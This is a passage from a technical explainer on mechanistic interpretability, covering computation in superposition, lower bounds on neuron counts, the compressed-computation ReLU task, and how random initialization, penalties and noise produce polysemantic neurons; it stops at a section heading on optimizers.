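One neuron can compute one AND, as $\mathrm{ReLU}(a + b - 1)$. A separate neuron for every pair of $n$ inputs takes $n(n-1)/2$ neurons, or 21 for seven inputs. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, get by with far fewer when $n$ is large. Each of their neurons reads a random subset of the inputs with weight 1 and has a bias of −1, so it stays at zero unless at least two of its inputs are on. With only seven inputs it is easier to pick the subsets by hand, and seven neurons are enough:

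| Neuron | Inputs it reads | Activation with 1 and 2 on | Activation with 1, 2 and 5 on |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4, 5, 6, 7 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 2, 3, 6, 7 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 0 | 1 |
| D | 1, 3, 5, 7 | 0 | 1 |
| E | 1, 3, 4, 6 | 0 | 0 |
| F | 1, 2, 5, 6 | 1 | 2 |
| G | 1, 2, 4, 7 | 1 | 1 |

For each pair of inputs, exactly two neurons receive both, and those two neurons share no third input. The reading for a pair is the average activation of its two neurons. When inputs 1 and 2 are on, neurons F and G both have activation 1, so the reading for that pair is 1. Ten other pairs use exactly one of F and G and get a reading of 1/2, and the remaining ten get 0. A pair's reading reaches 1 only when both its inputs are on, because no other pair of inputs activates both of its neurons. A cutoff of 3/4 therefore gives all 21 ANDs correctly, provided that at most two inputs are on.

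Each neuron takes part in six ANDs and detects none of them by itself. If the seven inputs are unrelated, all seven neurons are polysemantic.

The scheme fails when a third input is on. With inputs 1, 2 and 5 on, the reading for inputs 1 and 6 is the average of E and F, which is 1, although input 6 is off.

More neurons make such accidents harmless. In Hänni and colleagues' construction, each of the $m$ neurons reads each input with probability $r = (\log n)^2/\sqrt{m}$, so about $r^2 m = (\log n)^4$ neurons read both inputs of any given pair. Suppose one input of the pair is on, the other is off, and some third input is on. The third input triggers only the fraction $r$ of the pair's neurons that also read it, so the false reading is about $r$, which is small in a wide layer.

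Their theorem assumes a fixed limit on how many inputs can be on at once and requires every reading to be within $\varepsilon$ of the right answer. For large $n$, a width of order $(\log n)^8/\varepsilon^2$ is enough. This grows far more slowly than the number of pairs, but it may save neurons only when $n$ is enormous. Shi and colleagues calculate that for a million inputs, $(\log_2 n)^8$ is about 25 billion. A tolerance of $\varepsilon = 0.1$ multiplies this by 100, to about 2.5 trillion, which is more than the 500 billion neurons needed to give each pair its own.

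That result also assumes that each input has its own axis. If the inputs are themselves in superposition, the theorem gives a width of order $\sqrt{n}/\varepsilon^2$, up to logarithmic factors, though the paper's abstract gives the larger figure $n^{2/3}$. Stacking many such layers requires extra layers in between to stop errors from building up.

Hänni and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently wide layer with random, untrained weights permits an accurate linear readout of every AND. Being able to read an AND from a layer of mixed neurons therefore does not prove that training put it there or that later layers use it.

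### How many neurons computation needs

Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, proved the first lower bounds. They consider a network whose architecture is fixed and whose weights alone determine which $K$ ANDs it computes and in what order. There are $K!$ possible orders, and each needs different weights, so the weights must hold at least $\log_2 K!$ bits, which is of order $K \log K$. If the network has a fixed number of $m \times m$ weight matrices and a fixed number of bits per weight, then

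$$m \ge \text{const} \times \sqrt{K \log K}$$

The bound holds even if at most two inputs are ever on, and a version of the argument still works if the network is wrong on a fixed fraction, less than half, of test inputs.

For 1,000 ANDs, $\log_2 K!$ is about 8,530 bits. A single square matrix of 8-bit weights can hold this many bits with 33 neurons, so the bound allows about 30 ANDs per neuron. But it rules out the compression possible when sparse features are only stored, where the required width grows only with $\log K$. Going from a thousand features to a million doubles $\log K$ but multiplies the minimum width for computing them by about 47.

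Adler and Shavit also construct a network that comes close to the limit. It computes any chosen list of $K$ ANDs without error, using on the order of $\sqrt{K}\log K$ neurons and a fixed number of layers, with both inputs and outputs in superposition. The construction assumes that at most two inputs are on. For $v$ active inputs, the width they prove is larger by a factor of order $v 2^v \log n$. For inputs that appear in few of the ANDs, the construction assigns a random set of neurons to each output instead of to each input. Both inputs of an AND feed into its output's set, and the network reads the output by averaging over those neurons.

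Hänni and colleagues' first theorem is consistent with the lower bound, even though $K$ is about $n^2/2$ and the width grows only as a power of $\log n$. Their network always computes every pairwise AND, so its weights do not have to encode which ones to compute. They also leave the outputs on separate axes and do not count the readout that produces them. The lower bound limits what a general-purpose architecture can do, but it implies little about any particular function. Where the bound does apply, the scarce resource is the number of parameters, so it matters whether extra neurons add parameters or come from splitting existing neurons.

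Neither construction shows what gradient descent does. Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025), in *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, studied small trained networks and found sets of shared neurons like those in the second construction. Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained small networks on the all-pairs task and found that every neuron helps to compute every AND, which is a denser arrangement than Hänni and colleagues'.

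### One hundred functions, fifty neurons

The most closely examined case is a task in which a network must apply a ReLU to each of 100 features with only 50 neurons. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues devised it in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) to test a method for splitting a network's weights into components. Each feature is usually zero and otherwise lies between −1 and 1. Each also has a fixed random direction in a 1,000-dimensional space. A residual connection carries the input around the neurons and adds it to their output. The target for feature $i$ is $x_i + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i)$, so the residual connection supplies the first term and the neurons need to supply the second.

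The obvious solution gives one neuron each to 50 features and ignores the other 50. An ignored feature has an expected squared error of $1/6$ when active, so the average over all 100 is $1/12$, or 0.083. The trained network had a lower error and spread each feature over several neurons. Braun and colleagues were unsure whether it was computing in superposition, because they suspected that its solution depended less on sparsity than computation in superposition should. They could not settle the question, so they called it "compressed computation" instead.

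Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, found a flaw in the task. An earlier version of their analysis (2025) put the trained network's loss at about 0.06. Let $E$ be the matrix whose columns are the features' random directions. The residual connection passes on $E^\top E x$ instead of $x$, because random directions are only nearly at right angles. The neurons have to make up the difference, so their real target is

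$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + Mx, \qquad M = I - E^\top E$$

The entries of $M$ off the diagonal are small, typically about 0.03, but they mix every feature into every other feature's target.

Without $M$, the network no longer beat the baseline on sparse inputs. When Bhagat and colleagues replaced $M$ with random matrices with increasingly large entries, the loss fell until the entries had a standard deviation of about 0.03, then rose. To test whether mixing only helped the network find a good solution that it could then keep without mixing, they trained a network with mixing and then continued training without it. The loss went straight back to the baseline.

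A short argument explains why the baseline is so hard to beat. The neurons have no biases, so if only feature $i$ is active, with a positive value $x$, the output is $x$ times some fixed vector $c_i$. Every $c_i$ is a combination of the 50 neurons' output directions, so the matrix $C$ with columns $c_i$ has rank at most 50. To be right about every feature, $C$ would have to be the $100 \times 100$ identity matrix. The Eckart–Young theorem, which gives the smallest error of a low-rank approximation, says that

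$$\|I - C\|^2 \ge 50$$

where the left side is the sum of squared entries. Ignoring 50 features gives exactly 50. On inputs with one active feature, then, no way of sharing the neurons can have a lower squared error than dropping half the features.

With mixing, the matrix to match for positive inputs is $I + M$. Some combinations of features shrink under $I + M$, and leaving those out costs less than leaving out whole features. On the other hand, negative inputs now have a nonzero target, $Mx$. Suppose the network keeps the 50 largest directions of $I + M$ and outputs nothing for negative inputs. If $M$ is random and symmetric with entries of standard deviation $\sigma$, the loss is roughly

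$$\tfrac{1}{12}\,(1 - 17\sigma + 300\sigma^2)$$

It is lowest, at about 0.063, when $\sigma \approx 0.028$. Both numbers are close to what Bhagat and colleagues measured. They also found that the neurons' input and output directions lay mostly among the top 50 directions of $I + M$, although they did not fully reverse-engineer the network. Shi and colleagues caution that the published curves come from single runs without error bars, but the rank argument makes the main conclusion hard to dispute.

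### Changing the loss

In *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) removed the residual connection, so the target was exactly $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$. They kept 100 features and 50 neurons, with two features active on average. The network computed half the features well and ignored the rest when they trained it on squared error, but it computed all 100 about equally well when they trained it on the average fourth power of the error.

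They compared the solutions by measuring the squared error on each feature and dividing the standard deviation of these errors by their mean. If half the features have no error and the other half all have the same error, this ratio is 1. Under squared-error training it was 0.999. They also trained networks with loss exponents of 2.5, 3, 4, 6 and 8, and the ratio was always between 0.028 and 0.046. The ratio barely changed between random seeds.

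With the same shortage of neurons, the network dropped features under one objective and shared neurons among features under the others. With squared error, each of the 50 neurons could serve one feature, so the network did not need polysemantic neurons even though the task required twice as many functions as there were neurons. With the fourth power of the error, each feature used 5 to 7 neurons and each neuron served 10 to 12 features.

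The shared solution is simple enough to describe almost completely. A feature has a weight of about 0.34 to each neuron in its set and about −0.02 to all the others. To check that the set identifies the feature, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim took the activation values that one feature produced and placed them on another feature's neurons. For every pair of features with sets of equal size, the largest output was then the second feature's. They also rebuilt the network from the list of sets and three fitted numbers: the weight inside a set, the weight outside it and the scale of the output. The rebuilt network's loss was 1.13 times the trained network's, while ignoring half the features gave 28 times the trained network's loss.

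It hardly matters which features share a neuron. When the researchers assigned five neurons to each feature themselves, with as little overlap as possible, the loss was 1.12 times the trained network's loss. Random sets with no attempt to limit overlap gave 1.9 times. The features in this task are independent and equally important, so nothing favours one grouping over another. This may be why neurons shared for lack of room would respond to unrelated things.

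Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim see the result as an instance of the random codes that Hänni and colleagues proposed. But they call the match suggestive rather than exact, because one task involves continuous values and the other involves logical ANDs.

### Why the exponent matters

The rank argument applies to the shared solution too, so its squared error cannot be lower than the baseline's on inputs with one active feature, but the error is distributed differently. According to Shi and colleagues, the network outputs on average about 0.81 of an active feature's correct value. For a feature with value 1, that is an error of 0.19, or about 0.04 when squared. The bound requires an average squared error of at least 0.5 per feature, so the other 0.46 or more must come from the 99 outputs that should be zero.

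If that leakage is spread evenly, it is about 0.07 per output. The squares of 99 such errors add up to nearly half the squared error of ignoring a feature. A network that doesn't share neurons has to ignore only half the features, so sharing doesn't reduce the squared error. The fourth powers of the same errors add up to only about 0.002, compared with 1 for an ignored feature. Any exponent above 2 favours many small errors over a few large ones, though the advantage is smaller near 2. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim report each feature's error only on inputs where that feature is positive, so their figures leave out most of this leakage.

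Computing layers can share neurons even under squared error, as Elhage and colleagues' absolute-value networks did. Those networks had a ReLU and a bias on every output, which could remove small leaks before they counted as errors. The 50-neuron network has a linear output, so any leakage remains. Whether a shortage of neurons produces polysemantic neurons therefore depends on how heavily the loss penalizes small errors and whether a later nonlinearity can remove them.

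## Sharing caused by chance at initialization

A layer with at least as many neurons as features can represent each feature with its own neuron. Gradient descent can still put two features on one neuron and leave other neurons unused. *Incidental polysemanticity*, which Victor Lecomte and three co-authors posted in November 2023, traces this to the random initial weights. By chance, one neuron starts out slightly more correlated with dogs than any other neuron is, and training strengthens that correlation. If the same neuron also starts with the strongest correlation with airplanes, it may end up representing both.

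Two conditions must hold for chance at initialization to cause sharing. Something must push each feature onto a single neuron, since otherwise features would not compete for neurons. And two features on the same neuron must not interfere with each other, or training would separate them. Lecomte and colleagues built a toy model in which both conditions hold and the number of shared neurons can be predicted.

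### The model

The network is a close relative of the ReLU autoencoder that Elhage and colleagues used. It has $n$ features and $m \ge n$ neurons, and it uses the same weights to write the features and to read them back:

$$h = Wx, \qquad \hat{x} = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h)$$

Column $w_i$ of $W$ is again the direction of feature $i$, and its entry $w_{ik}$ is the weight between feature $i$ and neuron $k$. The model has no biases. The hidden neurons have no nonlinearity, so their activations can be negative.

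The model departs from the earlier autoencoder in its data and its loss. The training set consists of $n$ inputs, each with exactly one feature on, at strength 1. The loss includes an L1 penalty on the hidden activations, which is $\lambda$ times the sum of their absolute values. When only feature $i$ is on, the activations are simply $w_i$, so penalizing the activations amounts to penalizing the weights of feature $i$. Output $j$ is then $\mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot w_j)$, and the loss is

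$$L = \sum_i \Big[ (1 - \|w_i\|^2)^2 + \sum_{j \neq i} \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot w_j)^2 + \lambda \|w_i\|_1 \Big]$$

Reconstruction is perfect if every direction has length 1 and no two directions have a positive inner product. Each feature can have its own neuron, with a weight of 1, or two features can share a neuron, with weights of 1 and −1. The output ReLUs separate the two, just as they did when two features had to share one dimension. A neuron can hold two features this way but not three, because two of the three would have the same sign.

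The penalty does not break the tie between these solutions. The sum of the absolute values in $w_i$ is never smaller than its length, and the two are equal only if at most one entry is nonzero. Therefore

$$(1 - \|w_i\|^2)^2 + \lambda\|w_i\|_1 \;\ge\; (1 - \|w_i\|^2)^2 + \lambda\|w_i\|$$

The right-hand side depends only on the length of $w_i$, and for small $\lambda$ the best length is slightly below 1. The total loss is minimized when every feature has one nonzero weight of that size and no two directions have a positive inner product. This holds whether or not some features share a neuron, so in this model a mixed neuron increases neither the reconstruction error nor the penalty.

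The two features on a mixed neuron point in exactly opposite directions, so each has a capacity of one half. A shortage of dimensions produces the same geometry, but here the layer has more dimensions than it needs. Overlapping directions in a trained layer therefore do not prove that the layer had too few dimensions.

### Three forces on the weights

Gradient descent with very small steps changes the weights at the rate

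$$\frac{dw_i}{dt} = 4(1 - \|w_i\|^2)\,w_i \;-\; 4\sum_{j \neq i} \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot w_j)\,w_j \;-\; \lambda\,\mathrm{sign}(w_i)$$

where $t$ is roughly the number of training steps, up to a scale factor. *Incidental polysemanticity* treats the three terms as forces. The first, called feature benefit, lengthens $w_i$ until it reaches length 1. The second is interference, which pushes $w_i$ away from any direction less than 90 degrees from it. The third is regularization, which pulls every nonzero weight towards zero with the same strength. The factors of 4 only change the scales of $\lambda$ and $t$, so the rest of the analysis leaves them out.

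Each weight starts as an independent draw from a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation of order $1/\sqrt{m}$, which gives each direction a length of order 1. The penalty $\lambda$ must be small compared with $1/\sqrt{m}$, or it would push all the weights to zero at the start.

At initialization, no neuron has more than a small part of any feature. With 4,096 neurons and feature directions of length 1, a typical weight is about 0.016 and a feature's largest weight is about 0.06. That largest weight accounts for less than half a percent of the direction's squared length, but in most cases it grows during training until it accounts for nearly all of the squared length.

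### Why one neuron wins

Suppose for the moment that there is no interference. A nonzero weight then grows at the rate

$$\frac{d|w_{ik}|}{dt} = (1 - \|w_i\|^2)\,|w_{ik}| - \lambda = (1 - \|w_i\|^2)\big(|w_{ik}| - \theta\big), \qquad \theta = \frac{\lambda}{1 - \|w_i\|^2}$$

Feature benefit pushes each weight up in proportion to its size, while the penalty pushes all weights down equally. Weights above the threshold $\theta$ therefore grow, and those below it shrink to zero.

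The difference between any two surviving weights of the same feature grows at the rate $1 - \|w_i\|^2$, which is the same for every pair. The weights therefore stay in the same order, and the one that starts out largest stays largest.

The threshold also rises during training. Since the length of $w_i$ changes slowly compared with the individual weights, its rate of change is close to zero, which gives $1 - \|w_i\|^2 \approx \lambda \|w_i\|_1 / \|w_i\|^2$. Putting this into the definition of the threshold gives

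$$\theta \approx \frac{\|w_i\|^2}{\|w_i\|_1} = \frac{\sum_k w_{ik}^2}{\sum_k |w_{ik}|}$$

This is an average of the feature's weights in which larger weights count for more. An average lies between the smallest and the largest value, so as long as several unequal weights survive, the largest grows and the smallest shrinks toward zero. The process can therefore stop only when one weight is left.

For example, suppose a feature has three weights of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.4, and its squared length stays fixed at 0.9 for simplicity. The threshold is $0.9/1.6 \approx 0.56$, so only the first weight grows. The gaps between the weights, initially 0.2 and 0.1, widen by the same factor. By the time the third weight reaches zero, the first two are 0.9 and 0.3. The threshold has risen to 0.75, so the second weight also shrinks to zero, and the first ends up at about 0.95.

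The speed depends on $\lambda$. With a length near 1, the gaps between weights widen at a rate of about $\lambda\|w_i\|_1$, so $\|w_i\|_1$ loses a fixed share of its value in a time of order $1/(\lambda\|w_i\|_1)$. This means that $\|w_i\|_1$ falls roughly as $1/(\lambda t)$. If the feature is spread evenly over $m'$ neurons, each weight is about $1/\sqrt{m'}$ and $\|w_i\|_1$ is about $\sqrt{m'}$. The number of neurons carrying the feature therefore behaves as follows, up to constant factors:

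$$m' \approx \begin{cases} m & \text{for } t \le 1/(\lambda\sqrt{m}) \\ 1/(\lambda t)^2 & \text{for } 1/(\lambda\sqrt{m}) \le t \le 1/\lambda \\ 1 & \text{for } t \ge 1/\lambda \end{cases}$$

Lecomte and colleagues simulated the process without interference for 100,000 neurons and $\lambda = 0.00001$. With those values in the formula, the narrowing begins at about time 300. The feature is down to 10,000 neurons at time 1,000, 100 neurons at time 10,000 and a single neuron at time 100,000. Most neurons drop out early, and eliminating the last few takes most of the training time.

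### Benign and malign collisions

Interference matters little at first. Two random directions have an inner product of order $1/\sqrt{m}$, and about half of these inner products are negative, so the output ReLU removes them. Adding up the squares of the rest gives a total push of order $n/m$ against each direction, while feature benefit is of order 1. *Incidental polysemanticity* concludes that feature benefit dominates whenever $m \ge n$. At $m = n$ the two are in fact of the same order, so the argument is more secure for wider layers. But positive overlaps also fade quickly, because interference acts on both directions at once:

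$$\frac{d(w_i \cdot w_j)}{dt} = -(w_i \cdot w_j)\big(\|w_i\|^2 + \|w_j\|^2\big)$$

Left to itself, this makes every positive overlap decay exponentially.

Interference becomes important again late in training, when each feature has narrowed to a few neurons and two features still have sizable weights on the same neuron. Lecomte and colleagues say that two features collide if they start out most strongly tied to the same neuron. The outcome depends on the signs of their weights on that neuron.

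If features $i$ and $j$ share only neuron $k$ and their weights there have opposite signs, then $w_i \cdot w_j$ is negative. The ReLU sets it to zero, so neither feature exerts any force on the other. In this benign collision, both features keep concentrating their weight on neuron $k$, and the neuron ends up polysemantic.

If the signs are the same, the collision is malign. Interference then shrinks $|w_{ik}|$ at the rate $|w_{ik}|\,w_{jk}^2$ and $|w_{jk}|$ at the rate $|w_{jk}|\,w_{ik}^2$, so the smaller weight shrinks faster. If interference acted alone, the difference between their squares would stay constant, and weights of 0.5 and 0.4 would approach 0.3 and 0. The penalty drives the smaller weight the rest of the way to zero, and the larger can then grow back. If the two are almost equal, both can fall below their thresholds and shrink to zero. A feature that loses its weight in this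 neuron has to rely on one of its other weights, and the neuron ends up representing at most one of the two features.

"Benign" describes only a collision's effect on the network's loss. Benign collisions are the ones that make the network hard to interpret, because training removes the malign ones.

### How many mixed neurons to expect

By symmetry, each neuron is equally likely to have the largest initial weight for a given feature, so two features collide with probability $1/m$. Half of these collisions are benign. There are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs of features, so the expected number of benign collisions is

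$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2} \times \frac{1}{m} \times \frac{1}{2} \approx \frac{n^2}{4m}$$

Each benign collision should leave one polysemantic neuron. For 256 features, the estimate gives these figures:

| Neurons | Polysemantic neurons | Features that share a neuron | Neurons with no feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 64 | 128 | 64 |
| 512 | 32 | 64 | 288 |
| 1,024 | 16 | 32 | 784 |
| 2,048 | 8 | 16 | 1,800 |
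| 4,096 | 4 | 8 | 3,844 |

In the first row, the layer has exactly the number of neurons it needs. Half the features share a neuron with another feature, and a quarter of the neurons represent no feature.

Lecomte and colleagues trained the model with 256 features and widths from 256 to 4,096. The number of polysemantic neurons followed the predicted trend across the whole range, and the factor of $1/4$ was fairly accurate. In a later discussion, Lecomte added that every trained weight was either 0 or close to ±1, so it was clear which neurons carried two features.

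The factor holds even at 256 neurons, which is a little surprising because the estimate treats each collision between two features as separate from the others. In a layer this crowded, three or more features often start with their largest weight on the same neuron. Only about 40 neurons, not the estimated 64, start with both a positive and a negative largest weight from different features. Meanwhile, malign collisions push about 54 features off their initial neuron and onto another.

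Another way of counting explains why the total still comes to about 64. Each neuron offers two places, one for a positive weight and one for a negative weight, so a perfect solution puts $n$ features into $n$ of the $2m$ places. If every choice of places were equally likely, the expected number of neurons with both places filled would be

$$m \times \frac{n(n-1)}{2m(2m-1)} = \frac{n(n-1)}{2(2m-1)}$$

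which is 63.9 for 256 neurons and 4.0 for 4,096. So the features that lose their first choice seem to land on free places more or less at random, and many of those places are on neurons already in use. In this model, gradient descent avoids mixed neurons about as well as someone who picks a perfect solution out of a hat.

Lecomte and colleagues acknowledge that their theoretical guarantees for the narrowing process don't account for interference, and that their account of how all three forces act together is informal. They cannot yet calculate how likely a feature's largest initial weight is to stay the largest, since a malign collision may eliminate it. They suggest studying a very small $\lambda$, for which interference would remove all positive overlaps long before the penalty had much effect.

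### Why extra width helps slowly

Features no longer have to share neurons once the number of neurons $m$ reaches the number of features $n$. But chance collisions continue far beyond that point, for the same reason that two people in a fairly small group often have the same birthday. The number of pairs of features grows as $n^2$, so $m$ must also grow as $n^2$ to keep collisions rare.

With 256 features, the expected number of polysemantic neurons falls below one only when the layer has 16,384 neurons, or 64 per feature. If collisions are roughly independent, a layer of that size would still have at least one polysemantic neuron in almost two out of three training runs. The layer would need about 320,000 neurons for a 95 percent chance of having none.

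The $n^2$ figure applies to eliminating mixed neurons entirely. Reducing the proportion of features that share a neuron takes far fewer neurons. If there are $c$ neurons per feature, about $1/(2c)$ of the features share, however many features there are. Going from one neuron per feature to sixteen reduces this proportion from about one half to about 3 percent. A wide layer with many features would therefore still contain many mixed neurons, but most of its features would have a neuron to themselves.

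### Noise instead of a penalty

The workshop version, which Lecomte and five colleagues presented in 2024, adds that noise in the hidden layer can also cause incidental polysemanticity. Depending on its shape, the noise can replace the penalty in making the neuron axes special.

To see why, drop the penalty and add an independent random value with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$ to each hidden activation. When feature $i$ is on, output $j$ becomes

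$$\mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot w_j + z_j), \qquad z_j = w_j \cdot \xi$$

where $\xi$ is the vector of noise values. For a direction of length 1, the variance of $z_j$ is always $\sigma^2$, however the weights are spread over the neurons. Only the shape of its distribution changes. If feature $j$ sits on one neuron, $z_j$ has the same shape as the noise on that neuron. If the feature is spread over many neurons, $z_j$ is a sum of many small independent terms, so it is close to Gaussian.

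The shape of the noise distribution matters when the overlap $w_i \cdot w_j$ is negative. The output should be zero, and the ReLU makes it zero unless the noise is large enough to outweigh the overlap. Noise that stays close to its typical size outweighs the overlap less often, or by less, than noise with occasional large values. Excess kurtosis, which measures this difference, is negative for noise with short tails, zero for Gaussian noise and positive for noise with long tails.

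For symmetric noise and an overlap of $-\sigma/2$, the average squared error on output $j$ works out as follows:

| Noise on each neuron | Excess kurtosis | Error if feature $j$ is on one neuron | Error if it is spread over many |
|---|---|---|---|
| $+\sigma$ or $-\sigma$ with equal chance | −2 | $0.13\sigma^2$ | $0.21\sigma^2$ |
| Uniform | −1.2 | $0.18\sigma^2$ | $0.21\sigma^2$ |
| Gaussian | 0 | $0.21\sigma^2$ | $0.21\sigma^2$ |
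| Laplace (long tails) | 3 | $0.25\sigma^2$ | $0.21\sigma^2$ |

Short-tailed noise (noise with negative excess kurtosis) favors putting each feature on a single neuron, while long-tailed noise favors spreading features across neurons. Gaussian noise favors neither. These effects reverse for positive overlaps between features, but training removes those overlaps anyway. Short-tailed noise can therefore replace the penalty in pushing each feature toward one neuron. Which features end up sharing a neuron then depends on chance.

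Shared and separate solutions may no longer have exactly equal loss once noise is added, because any negative overlap between features then reduces the error on outputs that should be zero. The loss therefore depends on how the features are arranged as well as on how many neurons each one uses.

*Nonlinear dynamics of localization in neural receptive fields* (2025) found a related condition on the input data rather than the noise. Hidden neurons in its networks learned localized weights, concentrated on a small patch of the input, only if the data had negative excess kurtosis. Independent component analysis, a classical method for separating mixed signals, produced localized weights from data with positive excess kurtosis as well. For both noise and input data, the tails of the distribution help determine whether weights concentrate or spread out.

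### What if features occur together?

In Lecomte and colleagues' training data, no two features occur together. One reader of *Incidental polysemanticity* objected that the result probably depends heavily on this. The reader expected far fewer polysemantic neurons, and perhaps none after enough training, if each feature were on independently with some reasonable probability.

Lecomte agreed that the result was sensitive to the assumption but defended the assumption as fairly realistic, because most pairs of unrelated features rarely occur together. He expected the winner-take-all process to prevail most of the time. He also agreed that it would be good to measure the effect. The reader had suggested varying how often features occur together and seeing how the number of mixed neurons changed.

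Two features with opposite signs on the same neuron cancel whenever both are on. If the features co-occur, the shared solution therefore no longer has the lowest loss.

Gradient descent can leave two features sharing a neuron even when another neuron is idle. A neuron whose weights have all reached zero has zero activation on every input and contributes nothing to any output. A small change to one of its weights therefore has no first-order effect on the reconstruction, while the penalty holds the weight at zero. Once two features have settled on one neuron, neither can move to an idle one, however often they occur together and however long training lasts. Co-occurrence can only separate them earlier, while each still has nonzero weights on other neurons.

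A rough calculation indicates when co-occurrence could push the features apart. Let $p$ be the probability that feature $j$ is on given that feature $i$ is on, and let $a$ and $b$ be the sizes of their opposite-signed weights on the shared neuron. Near full length, co-occurrence adds a force of about $p\,a\,b^2$ that shrinks $a$. This is the force in a malign collision, weakened by a factor of $p$. Meanwhile, the penalty widens the lead of each feature's largest weight at a rate proportional to $\lambda$. If $p$ is much larger than $\lambda$, the features should repel each other before they have narrowed to one neuron. If $p$ is much smaller, the penalty narrows each feature to one neuron first, and the shared neuron stays mixed.

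On this estimate, each side of the exchange could be right for different data. The one-hot assumption would be justified only if features occurred together rarely compared with the strength of the penalty, $\lambda$. The simulation of the narrowing process used $\lambda = 0.00001$, and many pairs of unrelated features in real text probably occur together more often than that. The experiment cannot settle the question because each input had only one active feature.

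Sharing may return in another form when features co-occur very often. Two features that are always on together can share a neuron without error if both have a weight of $1/\sqrt{2}$. The penalty is then $\sqrt{2}\lambda$, compared with $2\lambda$ for two separate neurons, so merging is now the better solution.

*The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) offers similar theoretical evidence from sparse autoencoders, which must reconstruct their input accurately while keeping their code sparse. It concludes that their learned units become polysemantic when features are likely to be active together, even if those features are not positively correlated. Two common features that are statistically independent can therefore be enough. The result concerns a tool for decomposing activations, not the neurons of the original network, so it does not test the objection. But it is a reason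 to doubt that more co-occurrence always means fewer polysemantic units.

### Does the result depend on the penalty?

The same reader asked why the penalty was needed. Benign collisions don't increase the loss with or without it, the reader argued, so removing it should make every neuron highly polysemantic. Lecomte agreed that each neuron would have nonzero weights for every feature, but replied that without the penalty the layer would have no privileged basis, so it is unclear whether "polysemantic" is the right word. The reader found this convincing.

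Katta, another commenter, wondered whether the features lined up with the neurons, and suggested that a demonstration with a nonlinearity in the hidden layer would be more principled. The features did line up, since each trained weight was close to 0, 1 or −1. The suggestion about a nonlinearity is harder to dismiss, because a ReLU on the hidden neurons would rule out this model's benign collisions. If a feature had a weight of −1, the ReLU would change its neuron's negative activation to 0, the same value as when the feature is absent. Two features with weights of 1 on the same neuron would both give an activation of 1, and no later layer could tell them apart from that neuron alone.

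Jermyn and colleagues found unneeded polysemantic neurons in layers with a nonlinearity, so the phenomenon is not limited to neurons with signed activations, but the explanation there must differ in its details. *Incidental polysemanticity* mentions the possibility that two features never appear in the same context and the network uses the context to determine which is present. For example, a neuron that responds to both dogs and airplanes would do no harm if other neurons distinguished living rooms from runways. The $n^2/4m$ estimate would also have to change, because its factor of one half comes from the chance that two weights have opposite signs.

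Lecomte and colleagues note that few networks are trained with an L1 penalty on their activations, and that this penalty is not the main reason neuron axes are special in modern networks. They would like to see the same analysis for activation functions and for layer normalization, which rescales a layer's activations on each input.

Other simplifications seem harmless. Using the same weights for encoding and decoding should not matter much, because feature benefit would make two separate sets of weights grow alike, especially if they started small. The features could also be any set of perpendicular directions in the input, rather than separate coordinates, because a fixed linear transformation of the encoding weights would give the same training dynamics.

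## Mixed neurons without shared directions

In Lecomte and colleagues' autoencoder, a penalty (or short-tailed noise in the hidden layer) pushes each feature onto a single neuron, and two features sometimes end up on the same neuron. Without either, features can have perpendicular directions and not interfere with each other, even though every neuron responds to more than one feature.

### Rotated features

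Suppose two features each have their own neuron, and we rotate both directions by an angle $\theta$:

$$\begin{pmatrix} a_1 \\ a_2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} \cos\theta & -\sin\theta \\ \sin\theta & \cos\theta \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} f_1 \\ f_2 \end{pmatrix}$$

Unless $\theta$ is a multiple of 90 degrees, both neurons respond to both features. As in the earlier 45-degree example, the reverse rotation recovers the features exactly. If the next layer reads the activations linearly, its weights can apply that reverse rotation. The loss is then the same at every angle, so gradient descent does not favor lining the features up with the neurons.

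Adding neurons doesn't remove the polysemanticity that rotation causes. In a layer with $m$ neurons, a randomly oriented direction of length 1 has a weight of about $1/\sqrt{m}$ on each neuron, so a wider layer spreads each feature over more neurons, with less weight on each. Scherlis and colleagues name rotation as a separate cause of polysemanticity and set it aside.

With a ReLU on the two neurons, rotation can lose information. At 45 degrees, the inputs $(f_1, f_2) = (0, 1)$ and $(0.5, 0.5)$ both produce the activations $(0, 0.71)$, so no later layer can distinguish them. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) explains polysemanticity in general as a change of basis, using the example of an image classifier's neuron that responds to lipstick and wild boars. It adds that nonlinear activation functions only partly counteract this. The explanation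 is sufficient where later layers read the activations linearly. Where each neuron has its own nonlinearity, rotation usually loses information, so another explanation is needed for why training produces it.

### Which axes are special in a transformer

A transformer, the architecture behind most language models, keeps a running vector, called the residual stream, for each token (a word or part of one). Attention layers move information between tokens. MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers contain the neurons. Both kinds of layer read from the stream and add their results to it.

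Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, pointed out that layers read from and write to the residual stream linearly, apart from a normalization step. The stream therefore has no privileged basis, like a word embedding. Rotating it, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, leaves the model's output unchanged. The vectors inside an attention head have no privileged basis either, because the query and key matrices affect the result only through their product, as do the value and output matrices. MLP neurons do have a privileged basis because of their activation function.

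Rotation alone could thus explain mixed coordinates in the residual stream, but not mixed MLP neurons. It is probably not the only cause even in the stream, because an MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Halfway through a 50-layer model, 100 neurons have written to the stream for each of its dimensions.

### How the optimizer can make axes special

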